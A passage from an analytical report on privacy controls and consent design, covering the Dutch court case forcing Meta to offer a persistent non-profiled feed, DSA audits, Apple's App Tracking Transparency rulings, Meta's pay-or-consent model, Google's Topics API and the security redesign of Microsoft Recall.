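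The court did not decide whether Meta may make the non-profiled feed less useful by removing the route to direct messages, because Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order about that. Xiong found the same weakness on Zhihu. Even if a court makes the switch easy to find, people will avoid it if the non-profiled feed is worse for reasons unrelated to data.

### Meta's arguments

Meta's broadest objection was that a national court should not decide the matter. In AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025), a spokesperson said that it belonged with the Commission and that cases in individual countries threatened the EU's single market. The objection has some merit, because courts in 27 countries could each rule differently on the same button, and Meta would have to build a version for each. However, Fabbri explains in *Ineffective by design* that the DSA can be enforced through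 private lawsuits as well as by the Commission. Waiting for the Commission would also have left the reset in place in the Netherlands until it acted.

The company also said it had made substantial changes to comply with the DSA and had told Dutch users how to turn personalisation off. It argued that any order should lapse after the election, when the matter would no longer be urgent. It said it could not comply within two weeks because the work would take six to twelve months.

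Fabbri thinks the last two arguments together show that Meta never meant to comply, since the order would have expired before the work was finished. That seems too strong, because defendants often make several arguments in case some fail. Bits of Freedom's view that two weeks was enough also proved wrong. It had pointed out that X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already remembered the user's setting, which shows that the feature is feasible but is weak evidence of how long it takes to add to Facebook.

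When Meta asked for extra time, it said the changes affected core systems and had to pass privacy and security checks, testing, and approval by Apple and Google for their app stores. It now expected to finish by 31 January 2026. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks, and on 28 October it suspended the order until 31 December. The election took place on 29 October, so the change that Bits of Freedom had wanted for the campaign came too late.

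### The new feed and the appeals

Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling. That is about half the shortest time it had first asked for. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) reports that Dutch users can now choose a feed that contains only posts from accounts they follow, newest first, and that this setting stays on. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because of bugs. On Facebook alone, 4% of the 9.9 million Dutch users is about 400,000 people.

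Meta had appealed against the October ruling. Just before the hearing on 26 January it withdrew its main objections, so it no longer disputed in this appeal that its design had broken the DSA. It kept its procedural points, chiefly that the case was not urgent. It still disagrees with the finding and told Reuters it would challenge it in "full scale" proceedings (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*).

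The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order on 10 March. It held that a claim to stop a continuing breach of the DSA is urgent by nature, with or without an election. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because the old limit gave a company as wealthy as Meta too little incentive to comply. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The penalty is €100,000 a day, so it would reach the new limit after 100 days of non-compliance, up from 50. The new limit is still a twentieth of the €200 million that the Commission fined Meta in 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest technology firms.

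Bits of Freedom lost on a smaller point, its argument that people can't tell from the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram's iPhone app that another feed exists. The court thought that most people recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. Even if they do, they have no reason to expect a non-profiled feed inside it.

On 21 May Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reconsider the facts. The appeal was still pending when Fabbri wrote about it, in July 2026 or later. The order covers only the Netherlands, so for now Meta has a regional version, an option that Netflix had little use for in 2010. If Meta wins, it may be able to give Dutch users the same design as the rest of the EU again.

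### What the auditors had approved

The DSA requires very large platforms to hire independent auditors every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY found Facebook's and Instagram's options "directly and easily accessible". The Dutch judge later ruled against Meta on this point for four screens. Meta may have changed some screens between the audits and the ruling, but EY's reports on the two apps were almost identical even though the apps put the option in different places.

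The auditors used methods from financial auditing. They read documents, interviewed managers and checked that a control existed and worked on the day they looked. These methods suit a ledger, which changes only when somebody changes it, but a recommender keeps learning from new data, and its maker often changes the design. An auditor who taps the switch once and sees the feed change would also miss a reset that happens when the app next opens.

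At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but did not report by how much. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it could not get enough evidence that the options had worked properly throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed with evidence that was no stronger. If regulators accept these conclusions without examining the evidence, they will penalise companies whose auditors are candid about its limits.

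Companies' explanations of their recommendations cannot safely replace testing. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

They recommend tests with simulated users. To check a non-profiled option, for example, an auditor could give one account a history of cookery videos and another a history of football videos, turn personalisation off on both and compare the recommendations. If the first account still gets mostly cookery and the second mostly football, the platform is still using their histories.

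### Whether TikTok's controls change what people see

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, built most of the tools for such a test. They ran TikTok's phone app on simulated Android devices and had software decide which videos to watch. They also copied an account's history by recording the messages that the app sent to TikTok about each video, altering them to look as if they came from a new account, and sending them again. Several accounts could then start with the same history and behave differently, so later differences in their feeds came mostly from the new behaviour.

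The researchers tested ways of telling TikTok that a user doesn't want a topic, which is a different control from the non-profiled feed. Each account first searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 videos, then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching only those on its topic. Cooking videos rose to 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting videos also reached 44.5%, from a base of 1.5%.

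Copies of a cooking account then behaved in three ways for another 200 videos each:

| Behaviour | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that for an account with no interest in cooking. Over 15 further runs on the three topics, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five. The button therefore works, contrary to what many users believe. It is hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

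When accounts that had been skipping a topic began watching it again, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs. It came back less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues worry that people trying to give up something harmful, such as betting, could slip once and find their feed full of it. But the simulated users in this test watched every video on the topic that appeared, and a recommender that ignored such clear renewed interest would frustrate most people. A user who never wants to see betting again needs a permanent block, because TikTok treats "Not Interested" as only one signal among others.

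Each tap of the button gives TikTok another fact about the user, which is a further drawback for people who object on privacy grounds. Only the non-profiled feed lets them change what they see without telling the company more about themselves.

### How many people use these options

There is better evidence on how many people say they would turn personalisation off than on how many actually do. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, and about 20% said they would opt out. Germans were especially likely to say this. People who worried about privacy, disliked recommendations or knew that recommenders exist were also more likely to say they would opt out.

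Actual use is probably much lower. In March 2025 TikTok counted 2.6 million people in the EU who had filtered out a keyword or hashtag, according to its report to the Commission, cited in *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026). That was fewer than 2% of its about 160 million monthly EU users at the time. Filtering a word is a smaller step than giving up the personalised feed, though it also solves a narrower problem.

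The Commission lacked good figures on the non-profiled feeds. In August 2025 it invited bids for research into, among other things, how often people switch to one. Older figures for Facebook and Instagram would be a poor measure of what people prefer, because the reset kept returning them to the profiled feed. Dutch figures would now be a better measure, since the option in the Netherlands is easier to find and stays on. If few Dutch users choose it, Meta will have a stronger case that people like personalisation, although many may still not know the option exists.

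### Feeds for minors

Optional controls help children least. Chapman and Steinberg studied internal company documents released in lawsuits by American families, school districts and more than 40 state attorneys general, who accuse social media companies of harming minors. Often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time limits and parental controls. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on reminders to take a break. Most of the released documents are ones the plaintiffs chose to cite, and some are several years old, but low use of optional tools is unsurprising.

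TikTok also limited how effective its tools could be. Its managers would accept a drop of at most 5% in the time minors and heavy users spent on the app. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on it, so the limit allowed a cut of about 12 minutes. A company that earns money from attention has the same reason to make a non-profiled feed unattractive.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both passed in 2024, reverse the default by barring platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed largely by its use of data, as one that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the user or their device. Platforms may still show posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow. A child would therefore start with something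 close to the feed that Bits of Freedom won for Dutch adults.

These laws restrict the use of personal data mainly to prevent addiction, and that aim can conflict with privacy. For example, California's law requires platforms to reasonably determine users' ages from 2027, which could mean collecting more information about everyone. A feed of popular videos can also scroll forever without using any personal data. Ending autoplay or limiting night-time notifications might reduce compulsive use as much as restricting personalisation does, and would leave recommendations alone. The best argument for targeting personalisation is that feeds are so hard to put down because platforms predict what each child will keep watching.

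The European Commission has taken up the same concern. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, and in July it issued preliminary findings against Meta. Fabbri quotes the Commission as saying that Meta had not properly assessed how features such as "highly personalised recommendations" encourage people to keep scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode". The findings are not final, and Meta can contest them. They concern risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, which a switch that few people use would do little to reduce.

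## Consent choices and advertising with less personal data

Few people look for a privacy setting, but many will answer a question that appears on their screen. European law increasingly requires companies to ask users before using their personal data for advertising. The answers depend heavily on the wording, which button comes first, and what happens if the user does nothing.

### How the question shapes the answer

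An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, while an opt-out feature is on by default. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse measured the difference in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002). People who had just finished an online health survey saw an empty tick box labelled either "Notify me about more health surveys" or "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys". With the first label, 48% joined the mailing list by ticking the box. With the second, 96% joined by leaving it empty.

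Roughly half the participants therefore had no preference strong enough to make them click once to change the default. Some probably didn't read the label, and others may have taken the default as a recommendation. Neither figure measures how many people actually wanted the e-mails.

The position of the buttons also affects whether people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed 40 volunteers different cookie banners as they browsed. Moving the refusal button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

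Under the EU's GDPR, consent requires a deliberate act, so the default is no consent and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Companies can still influence how the choices are worded, what order they appear in and how much effort they take, and most disputes since 2021 have been about these.

### What Apple's prompt blocks

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires every iPhone app to ask permission before tracking the user's activity "across other companies' apps and websites". Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that apps can read. Suppose Ana's running app and her shopping app both send this number to the same advertising company. The company can join the two records and work out that a regular runner hasn't bought shoes for a year. If Ana taps "Ask App Not to Track" in the running app, Apple withholds the number from that app.

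Apple's rules also forbid substitutes for the identifier, such as matching people by a scrambled version of their e-mail address or recognising a phone by its settings and network connection (fingerprinting). Apple can withhold the identifier by technical means, but to stop these other methods it relies on finding and rejecting apps that use them.

The prompt doesn't stop an app from using data about what Ana does inside the app. Meta can also combine her activity on Facebook and Instagram without showing the prompt, because it owns both. This favours companies that already hold a lot of data. The games company Voodoo told French investigators that other apps might respond by making people log in, and pointed out that a user can reset an advertising identifier more easily than they can change an e-mail address.

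The best collection of consent rates is in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (2025), a ruling against Apple by France's competition authority. It draws mainly on figures from publishers and from Apple:

| Request | Share of users who agreed |
|---|---|
| Publishers' own consent banners | 65–83% |
| Cookies on websites, as estimated by the French privacy regulator | 59% |
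| Apple's prompt for other companies' apps, 2022 | 35–47% |
| Apple's separate prompt for its own advertising | about 20% |

An app gets the identifier only if the user accepts both the publisher's banner and Apple's prompt. If 70% of users accept the banner and 40% of those accept the prompt, the app gets the identifier from 28% of users. The Daily Mail's publisher reported nearly the same result. It could read the identifier for 68% of advertising requests before Apple introduced the prompt, 33% soon afterwards and 27% by October 2022.

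The gap between the banners and the prompt doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because publishers can show their banners repeatedly, whereas Apple's prompt generally appears only once. But the two requests cover some of the same tracking, and the figures imply that many people accept one and refuse the other moments later, so their answers are unlikely to simply reflect a settled view.

Agreement has risen slightly since. The measurement firm Adjust put the industry average at 35% in early 2025 and 38% a year later, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

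### Whether Apple went easier on itself

Apple sells advertising too, mainly in its App Store. For the first five months of the new rules it personalised its own advertisements by default. To stop this, users had to open the settings, choose "Privacy" and scroll to the end of the list. The controls for other companies' tracking were near the top. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined Apple €8 million in December 2022 for not getting valid consent.

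Since September 2021 Apple has asked users about its own advertising, but more gently than it asks about other companies' advertising. In its own prompt Apple uses the term "personalized ads" and says they help people discover relevant apps, whereas the prompt for other companies refers to tracking. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noticed that the button to refuse is at the top for other companies' apps and at the bottom for Apple's own advertisements.

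Apple argues that the two requests concern different things. It doesn't combine its own records with data from other companies, so by its definition it doesn't track anyone. The Autorité de la concurrence replied that a single company's records can be just as intrusive. Apple can link purchases and downloads to an account that a person uses on all their devices.

The 20% consent rate makes the complaint about wording less convincing. If gentler wording and a friendlier order gave Apple a large advantage, more people should have agreed to its request than to the harsher one. Perhaps people accept a new app's request because they want the app to work properly, and have no such reason to accept personalised advertisements in a shop. Apple's clearest advantage came before September 2021, while it was personalising its own advertisements without asking for the consent French law required.

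The French authority fined Apple €150 million largely because of the number of consent requests users faced. Apple's prompt had too little room for the information that the GDPR requires, so publishers also had to show their own banner. Users could refuse tracking with one response but had to accept it twice. The CNIL had suggested a small change, such as adding a link to further details, that would have let a single window meet both Apple's and the GDPR's requirements without weakening users' protection. Italy's competition authority fined Apple another €98.6 million in December 2025 over the same double request.

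Germany's case, by contrast, ended without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. In February 2025 the Bundeskartellamt, the country's competition authority, took the preliminary view that Apple might be favouring itself by applying stricter rules to others. MacRumors' *Germany Considering Apple's App Tracking Transparency Changes* (2025) reported Apple's warning that lobbying in Europe might force it to withdraw App Tracking Transparency. Apple instead agreed to redesign the feature, and the authority closed the case in August 2026.

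PPC Land sets out the terms, which apply only in Germany and last seven years. Apple must remove the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and make the wording and order of the two prompts more alike. Publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want to personalise advertisements, up from Apple's standard of one or two sentences. They can also merge their own banner with Apple's prompt, so that users answer only once. If they keep the two separate and the user accepts only the banner, they may show Apple's prompt again after 12 months.

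Merging the requests removes a nuisance, and a refusal still counts for both. The new wording is harder to defend. The CNIL had praised the mention of tracking as essential information because it alerts people to how much data a company may collect. The German authority removed the word because publishers found it alarming. "Personalised advertising" describes what Ana receives but not what companies do to produce it. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated prompts. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argues that the decision weakens a good warning, to users' disadvantage.

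Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said its aim was a free and informed decision, not the highest possible rate of consent. According to MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Make 'App Tracking Transparency' Changes in Germany* (2026), Apple still thinks the old prompt was clear and says Germany's data protection authorities agree. The advertising association ZAW (2026) believes the decision gives companies a basis for claiming damages. Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, so their effect on consent is not yet known.

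### How Meta ran out of legal grounds

Apple's prompt made Meta ask for permission to track people outside its own apps, and European law made it ask about advertising based on what people did inside those apps as well. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, and since 2018 Meta has relied on three of them in turn.

On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, noyb filed complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It objected that people had to accept the new terms or stop using the services, which it called forced consent. Meta answered that it didn't need consent, because its contract with users promised a personalised service that included advertisements, and it had to use their data to provide it.

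The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin, initially accepted this argument. Other European regulators did not, and their joint board overruled it. In January 2023 Ireland fined Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram. People join a social network to keep in touch with others, and the company can provide that without profiling them for advertisers.

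In April 2023 Meta switched to legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets a company use people's data without their consent if its reasons, such as detecting fraud, outweigh the effect on them. Three months later the EU's Court of Justice rejected this ground for Meta's personalised advertising, because users of a free social network can't reasonably expect the operator to use their data this way without their consent. In October European regulators extended Norway's temporary ban on personalised advertising under either of Meta's grounds to the whole European Economic Area.

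Consent was the only legal basis Meta had left. But the court had also said that people who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", and Meta based its next model on that wording.

### Pay or consent

From November 2023, Europeans had to either accept personalised advertisements on Facebook and Instagram or pay for a version without advertisements. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. From March 2024, a second account on a phone added €8 a month, so someone subscribing by phone with one account on each service would have paid about €252 a year.

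noyb complained again within weeks. It cited the head of a company that runs such subscriptions, who had said that 99.9% of visitors agree to tracking when the alternative costs €1.99, whereas surveys suggested that only 3–10% of people want personalised advertisements. A price has some of the same effect as a default, because accepting costs nothing today and refusing means entering card details.

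The figures don't prove that the 99.9% agreed against their will, because people who mildly dislike being tracked may still prefer it to paying. Meta also needs revenue to pay for its servers. But the only alternative to tracking was to pay for a version with no advertisements, so users could not choose advertisements that used less data.

The European Commission objected on this ground. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, explains that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to get consent before they use personal data from third parties for advertising. People who refuse must be able to use an equivalent service that personalises less. BEUC traces the rule to a 2019 German decision that stopped Meta from combining data from different sources without consent.

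On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for its pay-or-consent model. Euronews (2026) gives Meta's 2024 revenue as about €150 billion and the DMA's maximum fine as 10% of a company's turnover. The fine was about 0.13% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

### Advertising from the last two hours

By then Meta had already added a free version with less personalised advertising in November 2024. Chan (2024), in *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?*, reports that Meta would choose these advertisements based on what the person looked at in the current session, going back no more than two hours, and on their age, sex, location and engagement with advertisements. It would not use the rest of their history on the two services. Meta also cut the subscription price to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on phones.

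People who chose the limited version had to watch advertisements that they couldn't skip for a few seconds. BEUC argues that this breaks the requirement for an equivalent service, because showing advertisements with less data doesn't require interrupting anyone. BEUC is right that the interruptions aren't technically necessary. Meta's reason is probably commercial, since advertisers pay less for poorly matched advertisements and a break makes each one harder to ignore. But people don't have a very free choice if Meta can make refusal more annoying whenever refusal costs it money.

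The order of the screens may have mattered more than the breaks. Meta first asked people to choose between paying for a service without advertisements and using it free with them. A screen then told those who chose advertisements that they were "all set". The option to use less data came only after that screen, so anyone who stopped there kept full personalisation. BEUC thinks the vast majority never reached that option, though it gives no usage figures.

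After the fine, Meta made minor changes in June 2025 and larger ones in January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) said users would choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for advertising with more limited personalisation. Meta has removed the "all set" screen. But when BEUC tested the new version, the limited option still came after the choice about whether to pay, and Meta appeared to have preselected full personalisation for people who had it before.

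BEUC also objects to wording such as "Your ads will be less related to your interests". That sentence is true, and a fair description of the options would have to include it. The stronger complaint is that none of the screens mentions how extensively Meta tracks people who choose full personalisation, so users read only about the drawbacks of refusing.

The current version probably uses much the same data as the 2024 one. In its *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (March 2026), Check My Ads still criticises advertising based on a single session, arguing that likes, comments and the time someone spends on a post can reveal a lot. But BEUC found Meta's description of the data too vague to tell whether the company uses only what it needs.

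The Commission has been fairly encouraging but has not approved the model. The Current (2025) quotes it calling the new option "a very good step forward". heise online's *DMA* reported in December 2025 that the case remained open and that the Commission would ask Meta and others how the option worked and how many people chose it. In March 2026, BEUC's *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups’ analysis* (2026) urged the Commission to impose recurring penalties. Meta (2026), by contrast, says in its compliance report that it overhauled its entire business model to comply and that personalised advertisements bring huge benefits to users and the European economy.

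Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for preferring to settle with large platforms behind closed doors, which leaves courts and the public unable to check the result. Negotiation probably produced a third option faster than another lawsuit would have, but it left users without a ruling on whether the interruptions or the order of the screens are legal.

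### Opposite deletions in Europe and America

Meta has now restricted advertising data in nearly opposite ways on the two sides of the Atlantic:

| Data | US advertisements for housing, jobs and credit | Less personalised advertisements in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Removed from advertisers' options | Kept |
| Location | Only wide areas | Kept |
| Behaviour in the current session | Kept | Kept, for up to two hours |
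| Long-term behaviour | Kept | Removed |

Suppose Ana spends Monday evening reading posts about miscarriage. With full personalisation, this could affect her advertisements for months. In the European limited version, the effect should end by Tuesday morning, unless she engages with an advertisement on the subject. The American rules would not help her, because they leave her behaviour available for ad targeting.

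Suppose the publisher of an investment magazine wants to reach only men. Europe's limited version still uses sex to target ads, so it wouldn't help Ana see the offer if she wanted to. The American rules would require an advertiser to include women, but only when advertising housing, jobs or financial products.

The European deletion removes more of what Meta knows about its users. Demographic data adds little once a system knows a person's habits, but someone who chooses the limited version becomes something like a new user every two hours, which may be why Meta kept age, sex and location.

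Meta promised only to stop using a person's earlier behaviour for these advertisements. It can still record that behaviour, as it can with the non-profiled feed, but here it can also use the record to order the posts the person sees.

### Google's replacement for tracking cookies

Google tried to keep advertising personalised while giving advertisers less information about each person. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the browser. If an advertising company has code on both a newspaper's website and a shoe shop's, it can read its own cookie on each and recognise the same visitor. These third-party cookies let advertising companies track people across websites, much as Apple's identifier lets them track people across apps.

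Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox began blocking third-party cookies by default around 2019 and 2020. Google, which makes the Chrome browser and earns most of its money from advertising, announced a set of replacements in 2019 under the name Privacy Sandbox. In January 2020 the company said it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years.

Its first proposal for targeting by interest put each browser in a group of thousands with similar histories and told websites the group's number. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected in 2021 that the number would help companies fingerprint people and could reveal sensitive facts, since a group might turn out to consist largely of people with the same illness. Google dropped this design in January 2022 and replaced it with Topics, which worked as follows:

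1. Chrome matched the sites Ana visited to a public list of topics, such as "Fitness" or "Travel". The list grew to 469 entries and left out sensitive subjects such as race and sexual orientation.
2. Each week Chrome picked her five main topics. It did this on her own device, so her history didn't have to go to Google.
3. When a page asked, Chrome supplied up to three topics, one from each of the last three weeks. It chose each at random from that week's five.
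4. In 5% of cases Chrome substituted a random topic from the whole list, so no company could be sure that a topic was genuine.
5. An advertising company received a genuine topic only if it had recently been present when Ana visited a site about it.

Different sites could receive different topics in the same week, which made it harder for them to recognise a shared visitor. This protection weakened with time. If Ana's five topics never changed, a site she visited every week would have seen 5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 4.5 of them after ten weeks, ignoring the random substitutions. Two sites could then compare their lists. A shared cookie would identify nearly everyone in a pool of 1,000 people. Jha and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (2023), estimated that comparing topic lists could correctly identify up to 15–17% of them.

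Topics revealed much less about users than third-party cookies did, but more than Safari or Firefox, which blocked those cookies and gave advertisers no list of interests in their place. Apple and Mozilla both opposed the design, and in January 2023 a review group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, asked Google not to take it further.

noyb attacked the consent screen. Chrome had invited Europeans to "Turn on an ad privacy feature", and in June 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that people who clicked thought they were switching tracking off, when they were in fact letting Chrome work out their interests for advertisers. Google's view was that Topics was a privacy improvement over cookies. Even so, a label that mentions only the improvement is a poor basis for consent, especially while the cookies are still there.

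Advertising companies objected instead that knowing someone likes fitness is much less useful than knowing she left a particular pair of shoes in her basket, although Google proposed another tool for targeting ads that way. They also complained that Google would keep its own data from search and YouTube while its rivals lost the data they collected through cookies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in January 2021, so Google's privacy measure, like Apple's, became a competition case. A year later, Google promised not to remove the cookies until the authority's concerns had been met.

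Google postponed its removal of third-party cookies from Chrome three times. In January 2024 it blocked them for 1% of Chrome users as a test, and in July it gave up the plan to remove them for everyone, saying it would let users choose instead. In April 2025 it decided not to show a new prompt for that choice.

This left advertisers with little reason to adopt Topics, since third-party cookies still worked and gave them more information. In October 2025 the British authority released Google from its promises, and Google retired Topics and most of the other tools, citing low adoption. It kept a few, including one that stops a cookie set on one site from being read on another. Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default, but users can block them in the settings.

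## How objections have changed AI assistants

An assistant with access to a person's e-mail can read a message from their bank showing that they are short of money, which an advertising network would have to guess from their browsing. Since 2024, critics of such assistants have won delays, new defaults, stronger encryption and rewritten terms. Companies have also kept some features out of whole countries, but critics have seldom persuaded them to make an assistant read less of people's data.

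### Recall and its screenshots

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a tool for searching everything a person had seen on their computer. Windows would save an image of the screen every few seconds if its contents had changed, and software on the machine would extract the text. A user could then find a page by describing a dress they had seen on it last week. At one image every five seconds, an eight-hour day could produce 5,760 images. On the eligible computers with the least storage, Microsoft set aside 25 GB, enough for about three months.

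Microsoft planned to ship Recall on 18 June 2024 on a new line of computers, turned on by default. Its screenshots would stay on the machine, and Microsoft said it would not use them for advertising or to train AI. This largely met the objection that companies collect too much data, but it did not protect the screenshots from theft. Someone who stole the computer or infected it with malware could find months of the user's activity in one place, including messages and bank pages the user had closed long ago.

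The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, said on 22 May that it was asking Microsoft about the safeguards. The most damaging evidence came from people who tried an early version. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had once worked at Microsoft, found that Recall kept the extracted text in an ordinary database file. Disk encryption protected the file while Ana's laptop was switched off, but once she logged in, any program running under her account could read it. Beaumont infected his own machine with common password-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but reacted only after it had copied the Recall data. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool called TotalRecall that extracted and searched the file.

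Microsoft gave way within days. On 7 June it made Recall opt-in and promised stronger encryption, and on 13 June it dropped Recall from the launch altogether. In September it described the new design:

1. Recall saves nothing until the owner turns it on, and the owner can remove it from Windows completely.
2. To turn it on, the owner must set up face or fingerprint recognition.
3. Windows encrypts the images and the database, and a security chip protects the keys.
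4. Decryption takes place in an isolated part of memory that other programs cannot read, even with administrator rights.
5. The owner must prove their identity again to open Recall, and access expires after a time.
6. A filter tries to leave out images that show passwords, card numbers and identity numbers.

Microsoft began the general release of Recall on 25 April 2025, about ten months late. Recall kept its central feature, taking regular pictures of the screen. Turning Recall off by default probably protects more people than the encryption does. Many people in the health survey experiment kept the default, and a continuous record of one's screen is much more to accept than a few e-mails.

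The safeguards are good but incomplete. In December 2024 Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware typed card details into a text file and an identity number into a loan form, and the filter missed both, though it skipped the payment pages of two online shops. After setup, people can also open Recall with a PIN, in case their camera breaks. This weakens protection against a controlling partner who knows the PIN, and who would find a searchable record of someone's screen especially useful. In 2026 Hagenah released a new version of his tool. He found the encrypted store itself solid, but once the owner had unlocked it, Windows passed the images to a less protected program from which malware could take them. Microsoft did not consider this a vulnerability.

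### The apps that block Recall

Turning on Recall also affects the people who send the user messages. If a friend sends a message meant to disappear after an hour, Recall may keep a picture of it for months. Privacy International had raised this problem about assistants in general, and making Recall opt-in did not solve it.

App makers found their own ways to keep Microsoft's Recall from capturing their windows. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began marking its Windows app as protected content, as film services do to prevent copying, so the app's window appears blank in screenshots. Signal complained that Microsoft had given it no better option. The method also blocks ordinary screenshots and can interfere with the screen readers that blind people rely on, so Signal lets users turn it off. Two months later, the browser Brave found a way to block Recall without blocking ordinary screenshots.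 Recall skips private browsing windows, so Brave reports every window to the operating system as private.

Blocking by apps protects Ben better than any setting on Ana's computer, but only in apps whose developers add it. It also takes a choice away from Ana, who has to find Signal's setting first if she wants to search her own messages. Microsoft could, with little effort, have given every app a standard way to exclude a particular window, which would have avoided the problem for screen-reader users.

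### Complaints that aren't about privacy

Microsoft retreated again in March 2026, this time over Copilot, the AI assistant it had been adding to Windows programs. Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, announced that the company would remove unnecessary ways of opening Copilot, beginning with those in Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. Most of the complaints differed from those about Recall, although some coverage treated the retreat as part of the same backlash. When Davuluri wrote in November 2025 that Windows was becoming an "agentic OS", the angry replies were mainly about bugs, clutter and features nobody had requested.

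One way to separate the two kinds of complaint is to ask what would satisfy the person complaining. Removing the Copilot button from Notepad satisfies someone who dislikes it, even if Copilot handles data exactly as before, while someone who fears that malware will steal Recall's images would be satisfied by better encryption, even if the icon stays on the screen. By this test, the March announcement mainly responded to dislike. Removing a button may reduce how much data people give Copilot by accident, but it doesn't change what Microsoft is allowed to do with that data.

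Many people both see little use for AI assistants and worry about privacy. In Pew's February 2026 survey, most people who never use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and most also gave worry about their personal information. Crediting privacy objections every time a company pulls back an AI feature would therefore exaggerate their effect. It could also lead companies to fix the wrong problem, because someone who thinks an assistant is useless won't start using it when it becomes more secure.

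### Advertising based on conversations

On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI, and they could opt out only by not talking to it. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnicity or trade union membership to target advertisements.

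A coalition of American consumer and privacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop Meta's plan. Meta went ahead on schedule but left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. In the EU, it already had no legal grounds left for personalised advertising without consent. South Korea's regulator had fined it in November 2024 for collecting data on users' religion, politics and sexual orientation and letting advertisers use it. The American groups made much the same objections as European ones do, so the outcomes probably differ because the laws do.

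The list of excluded topics is weaker than it looks, because software has to recognise that a conversation is about health before it can leave it out. Ana might ask for a week of low-sugar recipes, comfortable shoes for numb feet and the opening hours of an eye clinic. She never mentions diabetes, but together her requests suggest it, just as ten habits can reveal someone's sex even if each is only a weak clue. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising with language models, warns that advertising systems may combine conversations with behavioural data to infer things that people never stated and would not expect the system to work out.

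OpenAI took a more cautious approach with ChatGPT. In February 2026 it began testing advertisements in the United States for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. It set these limits:

- Advertisements appear below the answer with a label, and they do not influence the answer.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them.
- No advertisements appear near health, mental health or politics.
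- People whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18 see none.
- Users can turn personalisation off, delete the data used for advertising, pay for a plan without advertisements, or stay on the free plan without them in return for fewer messages a day.

That last choice lets people refuse without paying, which Meta's European subscribers could not do in 2023. But people who refuse get fewer messages, which may not be enough for a heavy user of the free plan.

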